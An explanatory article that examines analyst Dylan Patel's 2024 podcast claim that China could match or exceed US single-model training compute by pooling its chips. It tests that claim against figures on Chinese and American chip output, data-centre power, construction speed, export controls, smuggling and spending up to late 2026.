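# Dylan Patel's claim that an "AGI-pilled" China could outspend the US on compute

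## What Patel said in October 2024

In October 2024, the American chip analyst Dylan Patel argued on a podcast that China could devote as much computing power to a single artificial intelligence model as any American company could, and possibly more by the end of the decade, if its leader, Xi Jinping, decided to, but he did not predict that Xi would. People often retell this as a claim that an "AGI-pilled" China could outspend the United States on AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and "pilled" is internet slang for converted to an idea.

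The argument matters mostly because of export controls, the American and allied rules that limit which AI chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. If China lags partly because it scatters the chips it already has, its government could narrow the gap by concentrating them, without importing any more.

### The speakers

Patel is the founder, chief executive and chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that grew out of his one-man newsletter. It tracks who makes AI chips, who buys them and where companies are building data centres. In 2024 it had 14 staff, and by his account nearly every large cloud company bought its data. He therefore had better figures than most people who talk about China and AI. But he gave them off the cuff in a joking two-hour conversation, and qualified several with phrases such as "I think" or "some absurd statistic".

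The conversation was an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *How the semiconductor industry actually works*, released on 2 October 2024. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, is not related to Dylan Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, 2026). The other guest was Jon Y, who lives in Taiwan and runs Asianometry, a YouTube channel on semiconductors and business history. He raised most of the political doubts in the discussion.

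### Compute, FLOP and gigawatts

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from clusters of thousands of GPUs, specialised chips whose market Nvidia dominates. During training, a cluster processes enormous amounts of data for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers.

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The shorthand 1e27 means 10 to the power 27. In February 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, Patel put GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, at 2e25 FLOP. On that figure, a 1e27 model takes 50 times the compute of GPT-4, a 1e28 model 500 times and a 1e30 model 50,000 times. Engineers also use "flops" for a chip's speed in operations per second, and Patel switches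 between the two senses.

Patel's rule of thumb in the 2024 episode was that an Nvidia H100, then the standard AI chip, needs 1,200 to 1,400 watts, including power for the equipment around it. A data centre with a gigawatt (a billion watts) of power can therefore run roughly 700,000 to 830,000 H100s. The biggest clusters at the time had about 100,000.

### The exchange

Dwarkesh Patel opened by asking, "If you're Xi Jinping and you're scaling-pilled, what is it that you do?" The term refers to scaling laws, the observed patterns of models improving with more compute and data. Patel jokingly told Jon Y not to answer, since that would be "bad for AI safety". Jon Y answered anyway that he would turn to espionage, contacting Chinese nationals abroad who had family at home and asking them for recipes and suppliers. He compared this with Yugoslavia's nuclear weapons programme, which, as he told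 it, listed what it needed and left the secret police to get it.

Patel doubted that a lack of secrets was holding China back. He suggested that it probably had many of the American labs' methods already but had not organised itself to use them. He then made the judgement that the rest of his argument depends on: "China just clearly is still not scale-pilled in my view."

Dwarkesh Patel asked how China would get a 10-gigawatt data centre running, and Dylan Patel began with who owns the chips. He said American AI was already split among OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and many startups, and that China's was even more scattered. He gave the example of DeepSeek, a lab doing "amazing stuff" with no obvious state backing. A scale-pilled Xi, he said, "must now centralize the compute resources."

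Patel reasoned from a rough count of chips, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript. He said that more than a million Nvidia chips a year were still reaching China, most of them H20s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the export rules, and that Chinese firms made somewhat less than a million of their own. American labs were training on about 100,000 GPUs at a time, while no Chinese company was known to have a cluster of that size, and the best Chinese models seemed to come from a firm with 10,000 or 16,000. China was therefore acquiring several times as many chips each year as the largest American cluster held, though an H20 is slower than an H100. It lacked an order from the top that, in his words, "XYZ company is now in charge and every GPU goes to one place". He dismissed electricity as an obstacle, citing the Three Gorges Dam and the aluminium industry.

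Jon Y objected that one giant installation would draw attention, and that somebody might slip a "little worm" into it in the middle of a training run. Patel was not persuaded, because operators can cut training systems off from outside networks. He was more worried about research, asking whether pooling compute would crush a lab like DeepSeek and put some idiot in charge. Jon Y added that a bureaucrat at the top, thinking about politics, becomes a single point of failure. Patel accepted that fewer independent teams would run fewer experiments and so get less capability from each chip, but he weighed this against the "immense gains" expected from scaling laws when compute is concentrated. "There is a balancing act there," he said, without saying which side weighed more.

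The host, Dwarkesh Patel, stated the claim most clearly. He said that American companies might together buy millions of GPUs, but with the chips split among them, nobody in America could do a training run as big as one by China as a whole. Dylan Patel did not dispute this. When the host later asked what export controls were for if China could get the chips regardless, Dylan Patel first answered, "Well they're not centralized though." On this view, the controls worked partly because China itself was disorganised.

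### The forecasts

Patel answered that question about export controls with five numerical forecasts, and he was less confident the further ahead he looked.

| Date | What China could have | Chips | How he put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | As many FLOP for one model as each American lab | Foreign | "if they decided they were scale pilled" |
| 2025 | A bigger model than any American lab's | 600,000 Huawei Ascend 910Bs | "If they put them all in one cluster" |
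| By 2026, or 2026–27 | A 1e27 model, with a 1e28 model in the works | Foreign | "They totally could do this" |
| No date | A 1e30 model before the United States | Not stated | "It's possible" |
| 2028–29 | More FLOP for a single model | Not stated | "There's a possibility" |

Dwarkesh Patel first proposed the 1e27 figure, as a question. Dylan Patel agreed and went higher, adding the 1e28 model. He insisted that foreign chips alone would be enough for the near dates, so it was "just a question of centralization."

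Patel based the 1e30 forecast on data-centre construction. He thought nobody in the United States was even trying to build a 10-gigawatt data centre, including for 2027–28. Later in the episode he called 1e30 "very possible in 2028 or 2029" for the industry at large, but added that this would be the total compute for a model, including synthetic data generation and later rounds of training, and that the initial run would use less. He did not say whether the 1e30 forecast for China was also a total. If it was, it covers all the work on one model, which is easier to spread over several sites than a single run.

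Patel's last forecast is ambiguous. He said China might have more FLOP for one model "even once the centralization question is solved", and added that neither party was solving it at present. He could have meant that China would lead even if America pooled its own chips. That would be a far bolder claim than the rest, and it is hard to reconcile with his remark a few minutes earlier that Western chip manufacturing, counting Taiwan, was "way, way, way larger than China's". His next sentence suggests a more modest claim. If AI is as important as he believed, he would bet that China will "centralize sooner than the West does". On that reading, China would lead because it centralized first, and only for as long as America's chips stayed divided.

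### The argument in premises

Patel never set the argument out in order, but it has four working parts:

1. China's leaders become convinced that more compute reliably yields more capable AI.
2. They pool the country's chips for one developer or one training run.
3. Power and buildings do not hold them back.
4. The chips China can import or make are enough.

From these it follows that China could match the best-supplied American lab on a single model, and might pass it.

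He asserted the third premise without reservation, saying China was "not restricted at all" in physical infrastructure. He asserted the fourth almost as firmly for the years to 2027, but only as a possibility after that, and he treated Chinese-made chips as a separate question. He thought the first premise was false at the time, because China was still putting its advanced chipmaking capacity into Huawei phones. He left the second open. He offered only the conditional bet, without predicting that Beijing would pool its chips, and he did not settle whether the benefits of pooling would outweigh the damage to research.

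The fourth premise is in some tension with what Patel said elsewhere in the same conversation. He judged that the controls on chips, as distinct from chipmaking machines, were working "quite effectively", and that smuggled quantities were small. A China short of chips could still match any American lab only because the comparison is between the whole country and one company. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that American compute stays divided, which Patel more or less took for granted in 2024. By 2026 he was describing compute becoming concentrated at OpenAI and Anthropic.

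### "Scale-pilled", "AGI-pilled" and "outspend"

The popular version changes two words. First, it replaces "scale-pilled", the term Dylan Patel used about China, with "AGI-pilled". That term came up elsewhere in the episode, once when Dwarkesh Patel asked who in the chip supply chain was AGI-pilled, which Dylan Patel never answered, and once when Dylan Patel was mimicking technology executives who feel they must believe in AGI in case a competitor does. The change does little harm. A government could accept that bigger training runs make better models and still doubt that AGI is near, but either belief would push it towards similar decisions. When Dylan Patel explained "scale-pilled" to Lex Fridman in February 2025, he said it meant deciding that "scaling laws are what matters", as the heads of Microsoft, Meta and Google had done, and he cited their multi-gigawatt data centres as proof.

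"Outspend" is the more serious change. The word does not appear in the October 2024 transcript, and nobody in it compares Chinese and American spending on AI. The large sums mentioned are for American firms: the $50–100 billion that Patel expected OpenAI to raise, the $30 billion or more he thought within xAI's reach, and Microsoft's capital spending of $50–80 billion. He also estimated that a cluster for a 1e30 model would cost "multi-hundred billion dollars", but he was discussing the industry's growth, long after the conversation had moved on from China. The episode's published description lists Xi becoming "scaling pilled" right beside "$1T+ in datacenter buildout", which may have helped people connect the two, though this is a guess.

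The claim that China could outspend the US also doesn't follow from what Patel said. If one country has five million chips split equally among five firms, and another has two million in one place, the second can do the larger training run despite having bought less than half as many chips. Patel made this kind of argument. It explains how the country with less compute, and presumably less spending on it, could still train the largest single model. A China that outspent the US would have much less need to concentrate its chips.

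Patel came closer to making a claim about money in two later interviews. He told Fridman about a new Chinese AI subsidy of a trillion renminbi, which he converted to roughly $160 billion and called "closer to the spending of Microsoft and Meta and Google combined" for that year. He took this as a sign that Beijing was only then waking up, a few days after DeepSeek's founder had met China's second-in-command. He also repeated his earlier conditional claim, but with more emphasis on chips. He said China could build the largest data centre in the world "if they had access to the chips", and "this is where the restrictions come in", although four months earlier he had said that foreign supply was enough.

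In September 2025, in Invest Like The Best's *Inside the Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2025), Patel said that China had put far more capital into its semiconductor industry than the United States had. He reckoned that the industry had received at least $400–500 billion over ten years through state firms, tax policy, land grants and government funds. He described the reverse for AI compute, with American capital going into the biggest data centres and the best models while China deployed fewer and slower chips and did not feel that it needed the largest cluster. He still thought that China could build faster if it chose to. He said it could probably smuggle in a lot of chips, and he bet that it could put up a 10-gigawatt data centre in a few years, while the United States would not have a single one that size for a while. If the West lost Taiwan, where most of its advanced chips come from,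 he said China could build "a way bigger cluster than us". A February 2026 interview with him is titled *NVIDIA's New Moat & Why China is Semiconductor Pilled* (2026).

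## Pooling chips and powering them

A developer can train a model only on the chips it controls. During a training run, thousands of chips each process a different batch of data, then combine their results before any of them takes the next step. A rival company's chips don't contribute, even if they are in the same city. The country with fewer chips could therefore still do the largest run by pooling them.

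### What a pooled China could have trained

Patel's most concrete example was the stock of 600,000 Huawei Ascend 910Bs. In the October 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast episode, he put each at "roughly 400 teraflops", or 400 trillion operations a second. An Nvidia H100 peaks at just under 1,000 teraflops at the same 16-bit precision, so the Ascends equal about 240,000 H100s. Analysts call this measure H100-equivalents, though they usually compare speeds at 8-bit precision, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does. The measure is rough because it ignores memory and the links between chips.

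Chips in a large training run do much less than their peak. Assuming 35% utilisation for 100 days:

600,000 chips × 4e14 operations a second × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 7e26 FLOP

That is about 36 times GPT-4's compute and more than twice what a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the largest size in late 2024, could do in the same time. A million H20s, which Nvidia rates at 148 teraflops each, would add 150,000 H100-equivalents and bring the total to 1.2e27 FLOP.

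So pooling would let China train the 1e27 model that Patel thought feasible by 2026, but he also insisted that foreign chips alone would be enough, which is harder to support. A million H20s would need more than seven months to reach 1e27 and about six years to reach 1e28. Patel was also counting some faster Nvidia chips, and imports build up over time, but even three million H20s would take roughly two years to train the 1e28 model that he said China could have "in the works".

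Later in the same episode, Patel forecast that an American company would have a cluster equivalent to a million H100s by the end of 2025. It could do 3e27 FLOP in 100 days, two and a half times as much as the Ascends and H20s together. He did not reconcile this with his claim that the Ascends alone could train a bigger model than any American lab's in 2025. He may have had different months in mind. He also admitted that "one cluster" was a loose term, since the American chips might be spread over several sites.

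No single American site seems to have grown that fast. According to *AI data centers*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site record of 100,000 H100s in August 2024 would have reached about 490,000 by the end of 2025. China as a whole had more, with an official total of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision by June 2025, or about 800,000 H100s, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). On these numbers, China could have done the largest single-site run of 2025 if it had pooled all its chips, much as Patel said, but that would have included the chips Chinese companies were using to serve their customers.

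By 2026 the advantage had shrunk. Trivium China (2026) put Inner Mongolia's AI compute at 277 exaflops in May, roughly 17% of the national total. That implies a national total equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, if the figure uses the same precision. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest American site by computing capacity, has about 1.2 million.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
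|---|---|---|
| 600,000 Ascend 910Bs | 240,000 | 7e26 |
| The same plus a million H20s | 390,000 | 1.2e27 |
| All of China, June 2025 | 800,000 | 2.4e27 |
| Patel's forecast for one US cluster, end of 2025 | 1,000,000 | 3e27 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,200,000 | 3.5e27 |
| All of China, May 2026 | 1,600,000 | 4.9e27 |

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel said that Anthropic and OpenAI would each have more than five gigawatts by the end of 2026. By his old rule of thumb, five gigawatts can power 3.8 million H100s, over twice the Chinese total for May.

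Barath Harithas, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, made the case for pooling at greater length in the center's paper *Securing the AGI Laurel*. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips to China's 4.6 million by the end of 2025, but argued that China needed only one lab with enough chips: "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." He thought China could already match clusters of 100,000 GPUs and might keep up as they grew towards a million, but he expected the strategy to "hit a wall" once a single model required millions, perhaps by 2030. His chip counts come largely from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, so the paper does little to confirm Patel's argument independently.

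### Could a 10-gigawatt site reach 1e30?

Patel's 1e30 forecast for China was based on a 10-gigawatt data centre. Such a site's total computing capacity depends on how much computing it gets from each watt. The estimates below again assume 35% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, and the second and third rows are based on Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity and power at existing sites.

| Chips in the 10-gigawatt site | FLOP in a year | Years to reach 1e30 |
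|---|---|---|
| H100s, at 1,200–1,400 watts each | 8e28 to 9e28 | about 12 |
| Huawei Ascend 910Cs, as in Inner Mongolia | 6e28 | about 16 |
| The chips in Colossus 2 | 1.3e29 | 7 or 8 |

Training at 8-bit precision would roughly halve these times. Patel said in August 2026 that the newest American chips did three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. With 8-bit training and one more jump of that size, a site with the best American chips would reach 1e30 in about a year. A site full of Huawei's current chips would take far longer. The forecast is more plausible if 1e30 is a total built up over several years.

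### How much a single run matters

Patel's later figures suggest that the largest possible training run matters less than it seemed to in 2024. In the August 2026 interview, he said Anthropic used less than 200 megawatts for about two months to pre-train its Mythos model, although the company had gigawatts at the time. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He also said that labs have trouble coordinating clusters in different places and that more chips do not always improve the later stages of training. He divided a lab's compute into 50% for research, 10% for developing the actual model and 40% for serving customers.

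Two hundred megawatts of chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2 would have the computing power of about 245,000 H100s, almost exactly that of Patel's 600,000 Ascends. If China had pooled its chips in 2024, it might therefore have had enough raw speed for the main training run of a leading 2026 model. Patel said most leading Chinese labs had only 100–200 megawatts each in 2026, with ByteDance well above that. Pooling would help them less with the final run than with the thousands of experiments that come first. But if AI systems take over more of the research, Patel expects a larger share of compute to go into training, which would make one big pool more valuable again.

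### What pooling would cost

Chips of different makes are hard to combine in one training run. When every chip must wait for the others before the next step, the slowest ones hold back the rest. Huawei's and Nvidia's chips also run different software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the Chinese software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips where they can get them. Patel thought American labs would use their older clusters to generate and check training data while the newest chips did the main run. China could divide the work between Nvidia and Huawei chips in the same way, but the headline total would then no longer measure the compute used in a single run.

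Chinese firms can build large clusters from domestic chips alone. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. That is a twelfth of the number of chips Patel wanted to put in one place. Government policy also restricts pooling domestic chips with foreign ones. Tao reported that data centres receiving state support must use only domestic chips, and that projects still under construction must replace their foreign ones.

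The chips need not all be in one building. Patel believed that American labs had learned to train across several sites, and cited Microsoft's contracts of more than $10 billion for fibre-optic links between data centres. When the host asked whether this would waste 20% or 50% of the computing power, he said that answering would require knowing the labs' secrets.

The loss of independent research is harder to estimate. Patel had conceded that fewer teams would run fewer experiments, and he returned to the point when he discussed nationalising the American labs. He wondered whether several companies, with secrets "shifting a bit" between them, would do better in the long run than one. His 2026 figures strengthen that worry. If half of a lab's compute goes to research, a bad choice of research director wastes more compute than a bad final training run. The same reasoning also supports Jon Y's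 objection to putting a bureaucrat in charge, which Patel answered only by citing the gains from scale.

### Electricity

Patel's claims about electricity were better supported, though some of his numbers were too high. He said China "adds as much power as like half of Europe every year". He was not far off on capacity. China's National Energy Administration reported about 430 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, when the European Union had somewhat over 1,000 gigawatts in total. But most of the new capacity was wind and solar, which run only part of the time, so China's yearly growth in electricity produced is a much smaller fraction of Europe's output.

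His figure of 10 gigawatts of Bitcoin mining around the Three Gorges Dam is hard to believe. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that all Bitcoin mining worldwide drew roughly 10–15 gigawatts just before China banned it in 2021, and that China's share had by then fallen to about half. The dam can generate 22.5 gigawatts, so the region has power on the scale he described, but other customers already use it.

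He also thought the world's largest aluminium smelter was in China and used more than five gigawatts. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a five-gigawatt smelter would produce a little over 3 million tonnes a year. Aluminium Bahrain, the largest smelter outside China, makes about 1.6 million tonnes, which works out at 2.6 gigawatts. Patel may have been thinking of a group of neighbouring plants. His underlying point still holds, because China makes more than 40 million tonnes of aluminium a year, which must take nearly 70 gigawatts.

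AI is a small load by comparison. Data centres of all kinds used 1.2% of China's electricity in 2025, according to Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, or 1.68%, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. Rystad Energy expects the share to reach 2.3% by 2030. Inefficient chips increase the power China needs. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei's flagship system used 2.6 times as much power as Nvidia's equivalent for the same amount of computing. A country with spare power can supply the extra electricity. By Patel's 2024 estimate, electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of running a large cluster, and the chips about 80%.

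### Building speed and the largest sites

Patel's claim that China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months has much less support. The largest operating Chinese AI site in Epoch AI's survey is the data-centre company VNET's campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) uses satellite images to track its construction. Workers began clearing the land in March 2024, the first building opened in July 2025, and by December 2025 the site had reached 221 megawatts and 123,000 H100-equivalents. The first buildings took about a year each, and the next group is taking closer to two years.

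Huawei's site at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has been slower. Construction began in October 2023, and the site had 170 megawatts by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Gigawatt-scale sites worldwide take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). A Chinese project on an emergency footing might still be faster, but nobody has ordered one, and companies short of chips have little reason to hurry the buildings.

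The American sites are several times larger. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these figures for November 2026, counting only the power for computing equipment:

| Site | Power in use | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW by 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW by 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 MW | – |
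| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 700 MW by late 2027 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 351 MW by early 2028 |

The gap is wider in computing capacity, with Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2. Patel was right that the United States would have a gigawatt site in 2026. He also seems to have been right that nobody there was trying to build a 10-gigawatt one, since the largest planned site in the survey, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, will have 2,263 megawatts.

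Chinese companies are planning bigger sites too. The energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab in August 2026 with a planned capacity of over two gigawatts and room for up to a million AI chips, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. VNET plans to build three clusters of about a gigawatt or more, totalling 10 gigawatts, but its target date is 2036. For now, China's capacity is large but spread across many sites. Ulanqab's data centres used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). That averages 0.9 gigawatts, nearly as much as New Carlisle can use, but the city had attracted 84 separate projects.

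### Eastern Data, Western Compute

China already has a national programme for deciding where computing goes, and its record is a fair guide to how well the state might pool chips. The government announced the programme, "Eastern Data, Western Compute", in 2021 and began it in earnest the following year. It aimed to move data centres from the crowded coast to the interior, which has plentiful land, cooler air and abundant wind and solar power. In 2022 the east had 80% of China's computing, and the west had 70% of its renewable energy.

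Much of the computing stayed in the east. ChinaTalk's Irene and Nick, in *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, note that only four of the programme's eight official hubs are remote, and that the eastern provinces of Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu topped a 2025 list of where the chips were. They blame a mistake about costs. Officials justified the move by saying electricity could be 70% of a data centre's operating costs, but it is only about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt site once construction and chips are included. Skilled technicians were also scarce in the west, and eastern companies disliked the delay in sending data so far.

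Local governments built anyway, hoping customers would follow. By late 2024 China had nearly 150 AI computing centres running and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. A state newspaper described one western centre that had filled less than half of its racks and was using less than 30% of the capacity of its installed servers. That centre may not be typical, but Beijing seems to regard idle capacity as a general problem, because in 2024 it set a target of at least 60% utilisation nationwide.

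Some of this waste would help a pooled project. Distance from customers hardly matters for training, since nobody is waiting for an answer, and a half-empty building already has power and cooling. But the empty racks would still need chips, and Tao noted that many of the western sites were equipped for storage and general-purpose work. The programme got provinces to put up buildings but had less success in getting the right machines into a few chosen places, which pooling depends on. The new five-year plan may improve the coordination, because the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the plan treats computing as a demand on the electricity system, to be planned for and connected directly to clean power.

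### Whether anyone would notice

Patel doubted that outsiders would spot a giant Chinese site, because a gigawatt is "like a drop in the bucket" among so many factories. Harithas suggested that a site could also go unnoticed among smelters or in the Three Gorges area. Researchers disagree about what satellites can show. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judged in *How to Catch a GPU* that they can find most sites above about 10 megawatts, a hundredth of the size Patel had in mind, when nobody is trying to hide them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellite images are good for following construction at a known address but poor for finding a site from scratch, and that they cannot show the chips inside. Epoch AI's survey covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, but only three are Chinese,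 according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, so the lack of a gigawatt Chinese site in the survey is only weak evidence that none exists. Epoch AI did know where to look at Horinger, and its analysts could tell from the blur of the cooling fans and the cars parked outside which buildings were running.

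## Whether China has the chips and the money

In the October 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast episode, the host asked how many more AI chips China could make. Patel answered with an estimate for SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, which manufactures Huawei's processors. He put its capacity for 7-nanometre chips, then about the most advanced it could make, at 25,000–35,000 wafers a month. A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a chip, and Patel assumed that 50–80 copies on each would work:

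25,000 wafers × 12 months × 50 chips = 15 million chips a year

35,000 wafers × 12 months × 80 chips = 34 million chips a year

Yet he counted only 600,000 Huawei Ascends. At those rates, SMIC could have printed that many in one or two weeks.

### From wafers to finished chips

Patel's main explanation in 2024 was that the wafers were going into Huawei phones. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave a commercial reason for this. Phone processors are much smaller than AI chips, so more of them work, and SMIC earns more from each wafer. Other AI chip designers also want the capacity. Cambricon, for example, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*, and SMIC would have to take wafers from other customers to supply them.

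The estimate was also generous about yield, the share of chips that work. The Ascend 910C uses dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each. Only about 80 of these fit on a standard wafer, so Patel's upper figure assumes almost none are faulty. At the 40% yield Jon Y mentioned as an example, each wafer would produce 32 good dies, for a total of 10–13 million a year.

Large dies are especially hard to make because a single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to have one. If defects fall at random, the yield, or share of dies that work, is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. A process that yields 40% at 665 square millimetres would yield 58% at 400. Huawei shrank its dies to about that smaller size for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason.

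The 910C and the 950 each have two dies, unlike the older 910B that Patel was counting. At a 40% yield, SMIC's wafers would therefore make 5–7 million of the newer chips, even if none of the wafers were used for phone chips.

Many of the dies in Huawei's chips came not from SMIC but from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues say that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies in violation of export controls. They put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, somewhat below Patel's earlier figure, and 805,000 in 2025. They say both numbers would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

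### Memory and lithography

By 2025, memory was the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed beside the processor. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Huawei's 910C chip needs eight stacks. Chinese buyers had acquired 13 million foreign stacks, 7 million of them from Samsung in the month between the announcement of American controls and their enforcement. Patel and colleagues calculated that this was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000–300,000 chips. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips with unlimited HBM.

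SMIC also lacks the best lithography machines, which print the circuits, but this problem is slower-acting. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses an older generation and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain roughly that far behind until at least 2030.

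### What Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. That is far more than Patel and colleagues forecast, mainly because Huawei put slower memory in half of them:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
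| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These numbers are uncertain. According to an earlier Bloomberg report, summarised in RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*, Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, enough for only 800,000 two-die chips. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

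Even on the higher estimate, Huawei's 2026 output equals about 880,000 H100s, less than Colossus 2 has. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is under 4% of Nvidia's. Half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training because Huawei designed them for the stage at which a finished model reads a user's prompt. Software is another obstacle. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, so it went back to Nvidia chips.

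More factories will help, but only slowly. Epoch AI expects that if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, its output will stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Peddie (2026) reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not meet demand.

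### Foreign chips

Patel's claims for 2025 to 2027 relied on China having access to foreign chips, so they depended on American policy. The United States banned sales of the H20 in 2025 and then let them resume. By then China wanted better chips. In January 2026 the US government began considering licences for the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 at 16-bit precision. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

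Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries of H200 chips to China were still negligible in July. The first shipments to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Each company had permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

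Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At about $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 90,000 H200s, enough for a useful cluster but only about 9% of the million foreign chips a year that Patel had assumed in 2024.

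Smuggling has mattered more than Patel previously thought. In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he said that China was still relying mostly on smuggled chips, dies that TSMC had made for Huawei's front companies, and HBM from Samsung. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, who had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive the month before, told a Senate committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) describes lawmakers' worries about middlemen in South-East Asia. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, so China's total could be well above what official sales suggest.

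Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, where buying them is legal. Patel said that many of the Nvidia chips Chinese companies buy end up in Malaysia or elsewhere abroad. A company can train a model on rented chips, but they would be a poor basis for a national project because Beijing could not move them to one site and Washington could order the owners to cut off access.

Congress is close to tightening the rules further. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting:

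- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location or inventory of exported chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

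None of them was law in early December. The Dutch government thinks the MATCH Act goes too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The Act could limit China's own production more than a ban on finished chips would, because SMIC still depends on foreign machines. But the 150 days could also give Chinese factories time to stockpile, as they did with HBM in December 2024.

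### American and Chinese spending

The United States spends several times as much as China on AI computing. The American figures below are the total capital expenditure (capex) of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, including some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The Chinese figures are bank forecasts that cover different groups of spenders, so the comparison is rough.

| Year | Four American companies | China |
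|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $240 billion | About $60 billion |
| 2025 | About $410 billion | $84–98 billion |
| 2026 | About $600 billion (forecast) | About $70 billion (leading internet companies only) |

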